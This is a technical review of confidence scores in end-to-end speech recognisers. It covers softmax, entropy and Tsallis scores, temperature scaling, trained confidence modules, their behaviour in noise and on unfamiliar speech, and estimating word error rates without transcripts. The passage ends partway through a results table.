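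The confusion distance looks at one frame at a time, so, like entropy, it can fail on a steady hum. If the network outputs the wrong phone with activations of 5, 2 and 1 in every frame, the average distance is 3.5 and the recording passes as reliable. The reverberation experiment was unlikely to reveal this weakness because echoes mostly blur the outputs.

These measures rely on the frame-by-frame posteriors of hybrid recognisers, and it was unclear whether they would work with end-to-end networks, which output text directly. *Performance Monitoring for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019) adapted entropy, the M-measure and the autoencoder to such a recogniser. The M-measure, computed on the decoder's posteriors, gave the best overall predictions, with an average error of 8.8%. On conditions missing from the training data, entropy and a small recurrent network trained to predict the errors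 were competitive with the M-measure.

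## Softmax and entropy scores in end-to-end recognisers, 2020 to 2026

Recognisers in the 1990s computed word posteriors from a lattice of competing transcripts. Most end-to-end recognisers do not build a lattice because their partial transcripts are hard to merge, and Laptev and Ginsburg add that computing posteriors from one takes considerable computing power. Whisper also has no separate acoustic and language model scores to compare, and Huo and colleagues conclude that the traditional techniques do not apply to it. The network still computes a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary for every token, and a confidence score based on this distribution needs almost no extra computation.

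### From token scores to word scores

The mean, the minimum and the product treat long words differently. If each of a word's six tokens has a softmax score of 0.95, the mean and the minimum are 0.95, but the product is 0.74. The lower score makes sense because long words are wrong more often. When Laptev and Ginsburg ran a CTC recogniser on clean audiobooks, 1.1% of the words with one or two tokens were wrong, compared with 5.5% of those with more than six. One likely reason is that common words have their own token, while rare words and names are split into several.

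Oneață and colleagues compared the three rules on a recogniser trained on audiobooks. They added up the logarithms of the token scores, which ranks words in the same order as the product. The areas under the ROC curve were:

| Test audio | WER | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easier set | 2.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Audiobooks, harder set | 6.0% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
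| TED talks | 13.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Crowd-sourced recordings | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Over all their tests, the product and the minimum were significantly better than the mean but did not differ significantly from each other. The drop in the last row is much larger than any difference between the rules. Oneață and colleagues warn against comparing test sets, because the recogniser makes different errors on each. But the share of wrong words does not directly affect the ROC area, so the fall from 0.82 to 0.65 probably reflects a real loss of discrimination. A high error rate does not always bring such a loss, since Jia and Van hamme measured an area of 0.79 on crowd-sourced recordings where their recogniser had a WER of 45.8%.

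### Why softmax scores run high, and temperature scaling

Training pushes a network to give the correct token a high probability. Once the network ranks nearly all the training tokens correctly, it can improve mainly by widening the gap between the correct token's probability and the others. On new audio, it can then rank a wrong token first by just as wide a margin. Laptev and Ginsburg call a recogniser overconfident if the median score of its wrong outputs is above 0.9, and they describe this as typical of CTC and transducer networks that have trained for too long.

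Some softmax scores are too low. Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and chooses the one with the highest total score. The chosen transcript may contain a token that was the second choice at its step, and a second choice cannot have a softmax score above 0.5. Jia and Van hamme found that correct tokens of this kind have scores that are systematically too low.

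Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. It divides every activation by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/T)

A T above 1 flattens the distribution and a T below 1 sharpens it. With T = 2, the clear frame with activations 5, 2 and 1 has a top posterior of 0.74 instead of 0.94, and the muddled frame has 0.42 instead of 0.51. Developers choose the T that makes the scores best fit the observed errors on transcribed speech. The most probable token stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot change the output of a recogniser that always takes that token, as Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Null Token Knows*. A single T also cannot lower the scores that are too high while raising those that are too low.

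Temperature scaling can reverse the confidence ranking of two recognised tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has 5,000 tokens. One winning token has a logit 2 above a single rival and 40 above all the others, which gives it a posterior of 0.88. Another has a logit 11 above all 4,999 others and gets 0.92. At a temperature of 2, the first posterior falls to 0.73 and the second to 0.05, because the small probabilities of the second token's 4,999 rivals have all grown.

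On TED talks, Oneață and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the ROC area of entropy scores, summed over each word's tokens, from 0.78 to 0.84. For softmax scores, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.81. Adding dropout to temperature scaling, which meant averaging 64 runs with random parts of the network switched off, raised the ROC area of entropy scores to 0.86, the best result of the study. Averaging four separately trained recognisers helped slightly less than temperature scaling. In *Pisets* (2026), a study of a transcription system for lectures and interviews, no method based on ensembles or on disagreement between models reliably outperformed Whisper's own scores.

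Oneață and colleagues chose the temperature on other TED talks, so the gains depend on having some transcribed speech of the new kind. A user without any would have to use a temperature fitted to a different kind of speech.

### Tsallis entropy

Laptev and Ginsburg wanted a similar effect without fitting a temperature to each recogniser. Their score uses Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy with an adjustable exponent α between 0 and 1:

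H = (Σ pᵢ^α − 1) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, H becomes the ordinary entropy. A smaller α gives more weight to unlikely tokens. At α = 1/3, the value that worked best overall, each probability enters as its cube root, so a token with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.1. The confidence score then rescales H to lie between 0 and 1:

F = (exp(−H) − exp(−H_max)) / (1 − exp(−H_max))

H_max is the entropy when all tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens it is about 151, so exp(−H_max) is practically zero and the score reduces to exp(−H).

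Suppose that the winning token has a probability of 0.95. The other 0.05 may belong to a single rival or be spread evenly over the remaining 1,023 tokens:

| Where the other 0.05 lies | Softmax score | Score from ordinary entropy | Score from Tsallis entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Spread over 1,023 tokens | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The softmax score cannot distinguish the two cases. A network that cannot match a sound to any word may spread its probability more evenly, with a perfectly even spread as the extreme case, and Tsallis entropy reacts most strongly to this.

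Multiplying token scores worked best for softmax scores and ordinary entropy, while taking the minimum worked best for Tsallis entropy. On the harder set of audiobooks, the area under the curve for finding wrong words (AUC-NT) for a CTC recogniser was 32% with softmax scores, 37% with ordinary entropy and 47% with Tsallis entropy. For a transducer, it was 28% with ordinary entropy and 47% with Tsallis entropy.

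The Tsallis score ranks words well, but its value is not a probability. The transducer got about 95% of the words right, yet the score's ECE was 29% and its NCE −2.22, because many correct words received low scores. A linear rescaling, 1 − H/H_max, gave the same ranking with an ECE of 2.9%. H_max is very large, so nearly all the rescaled scores lie close to 1, which gives a low ECE when the recogniser is nearly always right. The rescaled score's NCE was still slightly negative. Anyone who uses either version to reject words must first find a threshold.

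### Adding noise down to 0 dB

For their noise test, Laptev and Ginsburg mixed recorded noises into the harder audiobooks at SNRs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB. Error detection improved as the noise grew. They explain that the recognisers made more errors but gave them lower confidence than usual. At 0 dB, ordinary entropy did better than Tsallis entropy for the CTC recogniser, perhaps because the posteriors were already flat enough.

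Part of this improvement comes from the metric, AUC-NT, which also rises when there are more errors to find. Even so, the scores in this experiment did not collapse when the noise was as loud as the speech.

Results were worse on noise without any speech. At the threshold that rejects 5% of correct words on audiobooks, the best score for the CTC recogniser was the product of the ordinary entropy scores, which caught 40.5% of the invented words. For the transducer, it caught only 21%, while the Tsallis score with the minimum caught 38.6%. Even the best score would let through about 14 invented words a minute.

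### Whisper in noise down to −18 dB

Huo and colleagues tested a medium-sized English version of Whisper in much louder noise. They filtered white noise to match the average spectrum of speech and varied its loudness at the pace of speech, which gave a background without words. They mixed it with 400 short sentences at 29 signal-to-noise ratios, from +10 to −18 dB. At −18 dB the noise has more than 60 times the power of the speech.

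WER began to rise rapidly below 0 dB, but ECE and NCE stayed fairly stable until between −5 and −10 dB. Below that, the scores no longer fell in step with accuracy. Huo and colleagues call a token overconfident if it is wrong and has a softmax score of at least 0.7. From −18 to −5 dB, 11.1% of all tokens were overconfident, and at the lowest levels 22.4% were. The scores were mediocre at separating correct tokens from wrong ones throughout, with an equal error rate (EER) of about 25% even in light noise.

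Their remedy applies temperature scaling only to suspicious tokens, in four steps:

1. For each token, software collects the top posterior, its lead over the runner-up, the entropy, the five highest activations, the token's identity and position, and a summary of the first three seconds of audio.
2. A small network estimates from these features how likely the token is to be overconfident.
3. If the estimate is 0.5 or higher, a second small network chooses a temperature for that token, always above 1, so the correction can only lower a score.
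4. The software divides the token's activations by this temperature and recalculates the softmax. All other tokens keep their scores.

The two networks trained together on audiobook sentences mixed with the same type of noise at −18 to −5 dB. In that range, the method lowered the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 and raised the NCE from 0.06 to 0.19. Choosing one temperature for each noise level, which requires knowing the SNR, only lowered the ECE to 0.082. The results by noise level were less even:

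| SNR | ECE before | ECE after | Overconfident tokens before | Overconfident tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

The correction doubled the ECE at SNRs between −5 and 0 dB. Huo and colleagues describe this harm as mild, but many real recordings fall in that range, while speech at −15 dB is rare. At the lowest SNRs, the NCE was still slightly negative after the correction, so a constant score would have been at least as good.

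The EER hardly changed, partly because the first network flagged too many tokens. It found about 70% of the overconfident tokens, but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were overconfident, so the method also lowers the scores of many correct tokens. This brings the average score closer to the share of correct tokens, as ECE requires, but does not separate correct tokens from wrong ones much better. The test used the same type of noise as the training, so it does not show how the correction would work with music or a second speaker.

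### Why the two noise studies differ

The two sets of results agree fairly well where their noise ranges overlap. Laptev and Ginsburg tested noisy speech only down to 0 dB, and the breakdown that Huo and colleagues found begins at least 5 dB lower. Whisper's NCE at first rose with the noise, from 0.13 at 5 to 10 dB to 0.22 at −5 to 0 dB, much as error detection improved in Laptev and Ginsburg's study. Their test on pure noise, in which most invented words passed the threshold, also suggests that the scores break down when there is no speech.

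The choice of metric widens the gap, because additional errors raise AUC-NT, while ECE and NCE penalise every confident error. Laptev and Ginsburg did not test calibration in noise, and their best score was badly calibrated even without noise.

The recognisers also fail in different ways. Laptev and Ginsburg's systems can output a blank when a word is inaudible, which counts as a deletion. Laptev and Ginsburg removed deletions before computing any metric, so their test may have excluded some of the hardest words. Whisper is more likely to guess, and a wrong guess stays in the test as an incorrect token with a score. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of how well recognisers can judge noise-removal software, reports that Whisper made the fewest deletions of the systems it compares but the most insertions at low SNRs.

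Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations, which could have changed their result in either direction. One of their criteria was a low average log-probability. A confidence measure is correct when it gives a wrong output a low score, so removing such outputs makes the measure look worse. Other failures have high scores, and removing those would make it look better. For example, Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase, and each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. *Too Good to Be True* reports that, in the worst case, such loops produced more than 20 inserted words for every word spoken.

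Huo and colleagues do not report how many outputs their filter removed, and this number could affect the share of overconfident tokens. The low-SNR test contained 25,450 tokens, of which about 2,800 (11%) were overconfident. Suppose the filter had removed another 5,000 tokens, all wrong. Without the filter, the overconfident share would have been 9% if those tokens had low scores and 26% if they had high scores.

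A test on the smallest Whisper model suggests that confident failures can be common. In *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, Fang, Xie and Liu (2026) added Gaussian noise to about 2,900 audiobook recordings and picked the 100 with the highest model confidence. Their WER was 83.6%, compared with 45.1% for the whole set in Gaussian noise at 10 dB, so choosing the most confident transcripts was worse than choosing at random. Fang and colleagues do not analyse the text of these transcripts, so it is unclear whether loops were the cause.

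They also show that relying on such scores can increase errors. SUTA, an existing method, adjusts a recogniser to each recording by treating its confident outputs as correct. On these 100 recordings, SUTA raised the WER to 122.4%. With eight everyday noises at 10 dB, it lowered the average WER from 32.7% to 32.3%, but raised it for three of the noises, including babble.

### Newer recognisers in 2026

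Tsallis entropy has become a common baseline. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, applied it to Parakeet, a transducer from NVIDIA with 600 million parameters, using the mean to combine tokens. They set a separate threshold for each kind of speech:

| Test speech | Correct words flagged | Wrong words flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with artificial distortions | 9.7% | 41.6% |
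| Financial calls, clean | 4.0% | 23.7% |
| Accented English, clean | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| Newspaper sentences, clean | 0.7% | 7.4% |

Peng and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that entropy fails when the recogniser is confidently wrong on clean audio. They chose each threshold to match the false alarm rate of a detector they had trained, which made the thresholds much stricter on clean speech, and a stricter threshold finds fewer errors on any audio. Relative to its false alarms, entropy found more errors on the clean sets than on the distorted calls. Comparing entropy with the trained detector is fairer than comparing its results across audio sets, because both methods had the same false alarm rate. On clean financial calls, the detector found 58.0% of the wrong words.

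Distant microphones in real rooms are a harder test than artificial distortion. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) tested Nemotron Speech Streaming, another NVIDIA transducer, on meetings and dinner parties, where 16% to 25% of its tokens were wrong. Entropy detected these errors with an average precision (close to the AUC-NT) of 39% to 51%, about twice that of a random score. But a product that interrupts people to ask them to repeat themselves needs most of its warnings to be correct. With the threshold set so that 70% of flagged tokens were wrong, entropy found only 4% to 18.5% of the errors.

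In both the distant-microphone test and Peng and colleagues' test on distorted calls, output was counted as wrong if it differed from the same recogniser's output on a cleaner version of the speech. Errors that the recogniser makes in both versions, such as a name it always misspells, therefore do not count.

Softmax scores seem to work better on difficult audio when the recogniser has trained on similar recordings. Jia and Van hamme continued training their audiobook recogniser on dinner-party recordings and then tested it on others of the same kind. The softmax scores for words had an ECE of 10.8% and a ROC area of 0.83, compared with 23.8% and 0.79 on the crowd-sourced recordings, which the recogniser had not trained on.

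## Trained confidence modules outside their training domain, 2020 to 2026

A recogniser is trained to produce the right text, and its softmax scores are a by-product. Instead of using these scores to measure confidence, researchers can train a second, much smaller network to predict, from numbers inside the recogniser, whether each token, word or utterance is correct. This confidence module learns from the recogniser's mistakes on one collection of transcribed speech. On other speech, the recogniser may make different mistakes, and the numbers that accompanied errors in that collection may no longer do so.

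### How a module learns

*Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a confidence module for an encoder-decoder recogniser, the same general design as Whisper. For each output token, one layer of 256 units combines three vectors: the attention context (a weighted summary of the audio that the decoder uses at that step), the decoder's internal state, and the vector that represents the token. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), then converts the result into a confidence score between 0 and 1. The module adds only 0.4% to the recogniser's 184 million parameters.

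Many later modules also use the token's log posterior and the few highest log posteriors at that step. Removing these inputs from the module in *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) lowered its NCE on voice searches from 0.367 to 0.338.

Training starts from a finished recogniser, whose parameters stay frozen so that its transcripts do not change. The recogniser transcribes speech that has reference transcripts, and a program aligns the two. Matching tokens get the label 1, and substituted or inserted tokens get 0. If the reference is A B C D and the output is A C C D, the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the module's scores and these labels, which is the negative log-likelihood of Gillick and colleagues' coin flips. This pushes the scores towards the true probability that each token is correct, at least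 on speech like the training speech.

A good recogniser makes few errors on its training recordings, so the confidence module sees few examples labelled 0, the label for errors. To produce more errors, Li, Qiu and colleagues blanked out stretches of time and bands of frequency in the audio. The recogniser had trained with two blanked stretches of up to 40 frames each, while the module trained with ten of up to 50 frames, or up to five seconds in total. They also labelled the eight best hypotheses for each recording instead of only the top one. Wang and colleagues obtained extra errors by also transcribing with recognisers trained on three subsets of their data, which raised their module's NCE from 0.37 to 0.40. With these methods, the module learns what the recogniser's internal values look like when sound is missing or the recogniser was trained on less data. An unfamiliar accent or street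 noise may not affect those values in the same way.

Qiu, Li and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar words alone, using clean synthesised speech for 10,000 map queries containing rare names. The recogniser's WER was 17.9% on these queries, against 5.2% on ordinary voice searches. Their best module, which also compared eight competing hypotheses, raised the ROC area from 0.873 to 0.941 on voice searches and from 0.882 to 0.911 on the rare names. This closed about half of the gap to a perfect ranking on voice searches and a quarter on the rare names.

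That was still enough to be useful. The recogniser ran on a phone, and a server ran an older hybrid system with a large language model that covered more names. The software sent a query to the server when the average word score was below 0.85. It kept 87% of voice searches on the phone, with no loss of accuracy, but only 53% of map queries. The WER on the map queries fell to 9.6%, slightly below the server's 9.7% on its own.

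### Scores for whole utterances

A token-level module also learns in training to give high scores to outputs with deleted words. If someone says "turn the heating down" and the recogniser outputs "turn the down", all three words get the label 1.

The residual energy-based model of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, scores the hypothesis as a whole. It uses much the same features as a token-level module, but it averages its internal vectors over all tokens and outputs one number, the energy E. A low energy marks a plausible match between the audio X and the transcript y. The energy corrects the recogniser's own probability P:

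P′(y | X) = P(y | X) · exp(−E(X, y)) / Z(X)

Z(X) makes the probabilities add up to one and, like P(X) in the older recognisers, does not affect the ranking of transcripts for one recording. During training, the reference transcript is the good example and the recogniser's 32 best hypotheses are the bad ones. "Turn the down" is now a bad example, though each of its words is right. The confidence score is σ(−E), where E is the energy, so an energy of −2 gives 0.88 and an energy of 2 gives 0.12.

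On the harder audiobook test set, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding fully correct utterances was 0.529 with the recogniser's own log-likelihood and 0.679 with the energy model. Averaging the scores of a token-level module gave 0.501, worse than the log-likelihood, which needs no added module.

Another approach is to estimate the number of missing words. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR...*, trained one module to predict three things: whether each word is correct, how many words are missing in each gap, and whether the whole utterance is correct. From the estimated numbers of deletions D, insertions I and substitutions S, and the length L of the output, the software can estimate the word error rate:

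estimated WER = (D + I + S) / (L + D − I)

If a recogniser outputs only three of ten spoken words, all correct, and the module correctly estimates D, the number of deletions, as 7, the estimated error rate is 7/10, or 70%. In one of the paper's examples, the recogniser output "absolut" for the spoken words "upsal at", a deletion next to a substitution. A module trained on words alone gave "absolut" a confidence score of 0.62, and the combined module gave it 0.24.

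Over all utterances, the typical error of the estimate fell only slightly, from 22.6 to 21.3 percentage points on voice searches and from 30.1 to 29.2 points on map queries with rare names. An error of nearly 30 points is too large for the estimate to distinguish a mediocre transcript from a useless one.

The utterance score also transferred less well than the word scores. Qiu, He and colleagues used the utterance score and the average word score separately to choose among the recogniser's four best hypotheses. On voice searches, both lowered the WER from 6.4% to 6.1%. On the map queries, the average word score lowered the WER from 14.0% to 13.6%, while the utterance score raised it to 14.1%.

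### From audiobooks to news, talks and telephone calls

Li, Qiu and colleagues tested the 2020 module, trained on 100 hours of audiobooks, on newspaper articles read aloud. For words, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.935 with softmax scores to 0.970 with the module, and the NCE rose from 0.230 to 0.280. They fitted the mapping from scores to probabilities on audiobooks, so calibration used no transcribed news. But the shift was mild. Both kinds of speech are clean and read from a page, and the recogniser's WER was lower on the news (18.7%) than on the harder audiobooks (21.6%).

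Li and colleagues went further in their study of TED talks and telephone calls. Their recogniser and its modules had again learnt from audiobooks. The table gives the precision-recall area for finding fully correct utterances, where an uninformative score gets an area equal to the share of such utterances:

| Test speech | Fully correct utterances | Softmax | Energy model | Energy model with target-domain data |
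|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easier set | 68.6% | 77.6% | 91.7% | – |
| TED talks | 27.9% | 33.6% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Telephone calls | 17.3% | 34.9% | 52.3% | 61.0% |

The energy model was much better than softmax everywhere, but its advantage shrank as the speech became less like audiobooks. Its area under the curve was more than double that of softmax on talks, and half as large again on telephone calls.

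The last column shows the effect of adding untranscribed recordings and text from the new domain. The frozen recogniser's own transcripts of these recordings served as references. During training, the software distorted the recordings, ran the recogniser on them again, and labelled each hypothesis by comparing it with the transcript of the undistorted version. One in ten training examples came from the new domain. The module also received probabilities from a language model trained on text from that domain. On talks, the machine-made transcripts alone raised the area from 71.2% to 74.9%, the language model alone to 73.5%, and both together to 75.7%.

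When the labels come from machine-made transcripts, any mistake that the recogniser makes both with and without the distortion is labelled as correct. Li and colleagues warn that transcripts of very mismatched speech may be poor enough to give misleading labels. Their hardest test was the telephone calls, with a WER of 28.3%, so it is unknown whether the method would still help at 50%. The language model also used 25 million words of human transcripts of telephone conversations, and few people facing a new kind of speech will have such transcripts.

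Their calibration results probably required transcribed speech from the new domain. On telephone calls, the ECE was 6.1% for softmax scores, 1.3% for the token-level module and 0.8% with the added data. They computed these figures after mapping scores to probabilities, and fitted the mapping on "the dev set" without stating which one. The paper lists transcribed development sets for both the talks and the telephone calls, so they probably used these. The areas in the table do not depend on the mapping.

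The area under the curve for finding fully correct utterances does not measure how well a score detects complete failure, because one wrong "the" counts the same as a transcript with nothing right. On the telephone calls, 82.7% of utterances contained at least one error. Among the 200 highest-scoring utterances, 57.5% had errors when ranked by softmax, 23.0% with the energy model and 17.0% with the added data. Nearly all of the 200 lowest-scoring utterances had errors whichever score was used, and Li and colleagues do not report the WER for those utterances.

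Adapting the recogniser instead of the energy model can provide some of the benefit of new data. When the recogniser's encoder was trained further on untranscribed telephone speech, the area for the unadapted energy model rose from 52.3% to 58.5%. Then adding the new data to the energy model's training raised it only to 61.8%.

### Tests at word error rates of 38% to 59%

Jia and Van hamme designed a module that takes no vectors from inside the network, so it can work with any recogniser that uses beam search. For each token it takes eight numbers:

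- the token's score
- its rank among all tokens at that step
- the sum of the scores before it and the sum of those after it
- the four highest scores at that step

The rank lets the module correct the low softmax scores of right tokens that were not the first choice at their step. The word-level version has only 449 parameters and takes five numbers: the word's total score, the worst rank among its tokens, the two sums and the number of tokens.

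On familiar audiobooks, the score-rank module reduced the MCE for words from 17.9% to 8.2%. The harder test was on crowd-sourced recordings, where the recogniser had a WER of 45.8%. Jia and Van hamme tested every module twice, once after training on audiobooks and once after training on 20,000 transcribed recordings of the crowd-sourced kind:

| Word score | NCE, trained on audiobooks | ROC area | NCE, trained on target speech | ROC area |
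|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (no training) | −0.485 | 0.792 | −0.485 | 0.792 |
| Small network on decoder features | −0.278 | 0.774 | 0.073 | 0.780 |
| Transformer scoring tokens | −0.225 | 0.783 | 0.062 | 0.776 |
| Transformer scoring words | −0.327 | 0.772 | 0.302 | 0.862 |
| Score-rank module | −0.198 | 0.778 | 0.412 | 0.891 |

After training on audiobooks, every method had a negative NCE and so did worse than a constant score. Although the four trained modules made the scores less overconfident, softmax ranked right words above wrong ones slightly better than any of them did. But Li and colleagues' modules still beat softmax on telephone calls, where the recogniser had a lower WER and was trained on far more audio.

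Training the modules on the target speech made their scores much better calibrated. The ECE of the score-rank module fell from 18.6% to 2.3%. The recogniser did not change, so the softmax figures stayed the same. But only two of the four modules improved much in ranking, so training on transcribed target speech does not guarantee better discrimination.

Results were better for tokens than for words. The score-rank module trained on audiobooks had a token-level NCE of 0.248 and ROC area of 0.866 on the crowd-sourced recordings, compared with −0.029 and 0.853 for softmax. Jia and Van hamme blame the weaker word-level calibration on the missing top-four scores.

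They state that the module fails when training and test conditions differ seriously, for example when a module trained on clean speech is used on noisy speech, or when recordings contain new vocabulary and new acoustic patterns. The beam-search scores then have a different distribution from the one the module learnt. The module also needs retraining for a new language, and it loses information if the recogniser keeps few alternatives during its search.

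On dinner-party speech, when both the recogniser and the module were trained on similar recordings, the module lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for words from 10.8% to 3.4%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.829, compared with 0.828 for softmax.

*TeLeS* (Ravi, Raj T and Arora, 2024), a study of three Indian languages, covers similar error rates. It replaces right-or-wrong labels with graded ones, because a wrong word may be only a small misspelling. The label for a substituted word is the average of the share of distinct letters the two words have in common and a timing score that falls as their start and end times move apart. If someone says "down" for 0.40 seconds and the recogniser outputs "town", starting and ending 0.02 seconds late, the words share three of five distinct letters, which gives 0.6. The timing score is 1 − 0.04/0.40 = 0.9, so the label is 0.75. This does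 not mean a 75% chance that the word is right, and "town" would mislead a reader as much as any other error.

They trained the module on each language's own data and then tested it on a separate collection:

| Language | WER, familiar | WER, other collection | NCE, familiar | NCE, other collection | ECE, familiar | ECE, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 29.8% | 37.8% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 2.6% | 5.9% |
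| Tamil | 25.7% | 58.7% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 4.6% | 21.2% |
| Kannada | 23.7% | 56.7% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 7.0% | 14.6% |

In Ravi and colleagues' test, the NCE stayed positive, unlike in Jia and Van hamme's, but the calibration error at least doubled in every language. Ravi and colleagues still conclude that the method generalises well. They give no softmax or right-or-wrong baseline for the other collection, so it is unclear whether the graded labels helped there.

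### Moving a module to another recogniser

A confidence module can also face conditions it wasn't trained on when the recogniser is replaced. In *Utterance-Level Neural Confidence Measure for End-to-End Children Speech Recognition*, Liu and Lee (2021) trained a module on a recogniser for Mandarin-speaking children. The module used the scores of the ten best hypotheses for each utterance to predict whether the transcript was entirely correct. They then applied it, unchanged, to a recogniser trained only on adult speech.

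With the mismatched adult recogniser, the equal error rate (EER) improved from 19.5% to 16.2% on the main set of children's speech but worsened from 16.6% to 21.5% on adults' speech, which this recogniser should handle better. Liu and Lee explain that the adult recogniser got many more of the children's utterances wrong, and that the resulting imbalance makes the EER and the ROC area unsuitable for the comparison.

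They therefore plotted the character error rate of the accepted utterances against the threshold. With a good confidence score, the error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. For children's speech transcribed by the adult recogniser, two of the three curves had sharp spikes at high thresholds, which means that the module gave some of its highest scores to bad transcripts. Keeping only the highest-scoring transcripts would have kept some of the worst, and the EER did not reveal this. They suspect that children's conversations caused the spikes, because both affected test sets contain such conversations.

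### Whisper as the estimator

A confidence module trained from scratch learns only from the speech in its own training set. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) started from Whisper, which had already been trained on 680,000 hours of audio. They copied the model and replaced its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. The copy takes the audio and a finished transcript as input and scores each word at its last token. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the decoder on 1,700 hours of crowd-sourced English with right-or-wrong labels.

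They compared a small and a large version with softmax scores and with a conventional module of 96 million parameters, which had the same training data. All of them judged transcripts from the large Whisper model. The ROC areas on the training domain and on four of the eight unfamiliar test sets were:

| Test speech | WER | Softmax | Module | Small Whisper (39 million parameters) | Large Whisper |
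|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-sourced English (training domain) | 10.1% | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| European Parliament speeches | 7.1% | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| Dinner parties | 25.5% | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

Aggarwal and colleagues write that the conventional module beat softmax on all datasets, but by their own ROC areas it did worse than softmax on five of the eight unfamiliar ones. The large Whisper estimator was best on all eight, including three languages for which it had no confidence training. The small Whisper estimator was far better than softmax on dinner-party recordings but worse on Italian.

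The estimator needs only audio and text, so it can also score the output of a recogniser whose internal values are not accessible. On the harder English audiobooks, its scores for an unnamed company's transcription service had a ROC area of 0.938, against 0.862 for the service's own confidence scores. However, it requires running a second large model after the recogniser.

The large version probably generalises well because it was pretrained on so much audio, but that pretraining also makes the test less severe. Even on dinner parties, the hardest set, three in four words were right by WER. When a Whisper-based estimator scores Whisper's own transcripts, the estimator and recogniser use the same encoder. If noise has already destroyed the speech in the encoder's output, the estimator has no better evidence than the recogniser did. Aggarwal and colleagues did not test audio on which Whisper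 fails completely. They also recalibrated all scores before computing NCE, without stating what data they used, so the results support the estimator's ranking more than its raw values.

### Data from the new domain

Transcribed target speech mainly corrects the values of the scores, and in some modules it also improves the ranking. It is less clear how much a module needs. Jia and Van hamme used 20,000 recordings and did not report results with fewer, although a module with 449 parameters could probably learn from far fewer. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026) reports a similar case outside speech, in software that classifies Indian classical music. A confidence network trained on one collection of recordings did worse than the classifier's top posterior on another. Fine-tuning the network on a labelled 5% of the new collection raised its area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors from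 40.2% to 97.9%. Choosing one label for a piece of music is simpler than transcribing speech, so this result may not carry over.

Someone with a large archive of similar recordings can pay for a few hours of transcripts, retrain the module and check the result. They could also use the same transcripts to improve the recogniser, which would reduce the number of errors to detect.

A live service rarely has this option. It needs a reliable score for a single call made on a failing microphone, or in an accent the developers never collected, when nobody has transcribed similar calls. Even the cheaper method, which uses untranscribed recordings and matching text, requires someone to have noticed the new kind of speech and gathered examples of it. The module's scores do not show that the speech is outside its training domain. Jia and Van hamme could see that the NCE had turned negative only because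 they had reference transcripts for the crowd-sourced recordings.

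## Estimating the error rate of a recording without a transcript, 2014 to 2026

Most of the scores described so far apply to tokens or words and have to be combined to judge a whole recording. Since 2014, several groups have instead trained models to predict the word error rate (WER) of an utterance, a recording or a test set directly. WER includes deletions, which word scores leave out. If the estimates are accurate, a user who wants to discard transcripts with more than half the words wrong can also set the limit at 50%.

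The monitors for hybrid recognisers could also predict WER, but they needed the network's posteriors. Most newer estimators need only the audio and the finished transcript, so they can be used, for example, on online video captions, where viewers cannot see how the software produced the text.

### Learning from transcripts of known quality

Negri, Turchi and colleagues (2014), in *Quality Estimation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, borrowed the approach from machine translation, where programs already estimated a translation's quality from the source sentence and the output. Each training example consisted of an utterance, a recogniser's transcript of it and the transcript's true WER. The team described each example with up to 68 numbers. Sixteen, such as word posteriors, came from inside the recogniser. The others described the sound (such as loudness), the alignment of text and audio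 (words per second, length of pauses) and the text (its probability under a language model).

For comparison, they used a constant guess, which gives every utterance the average WER of the training examples. They worked with TED talks from two years and the output of competing recognisers, and tested on the later year's talks. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, without any information from inside the recogniser:

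| Training examples | Best recogniser: estimator | Best recogniser: constant guess | Weakest recogniser: estimator | Weakest recogniser: constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recogniser, same year | 11.2 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 19.7 |
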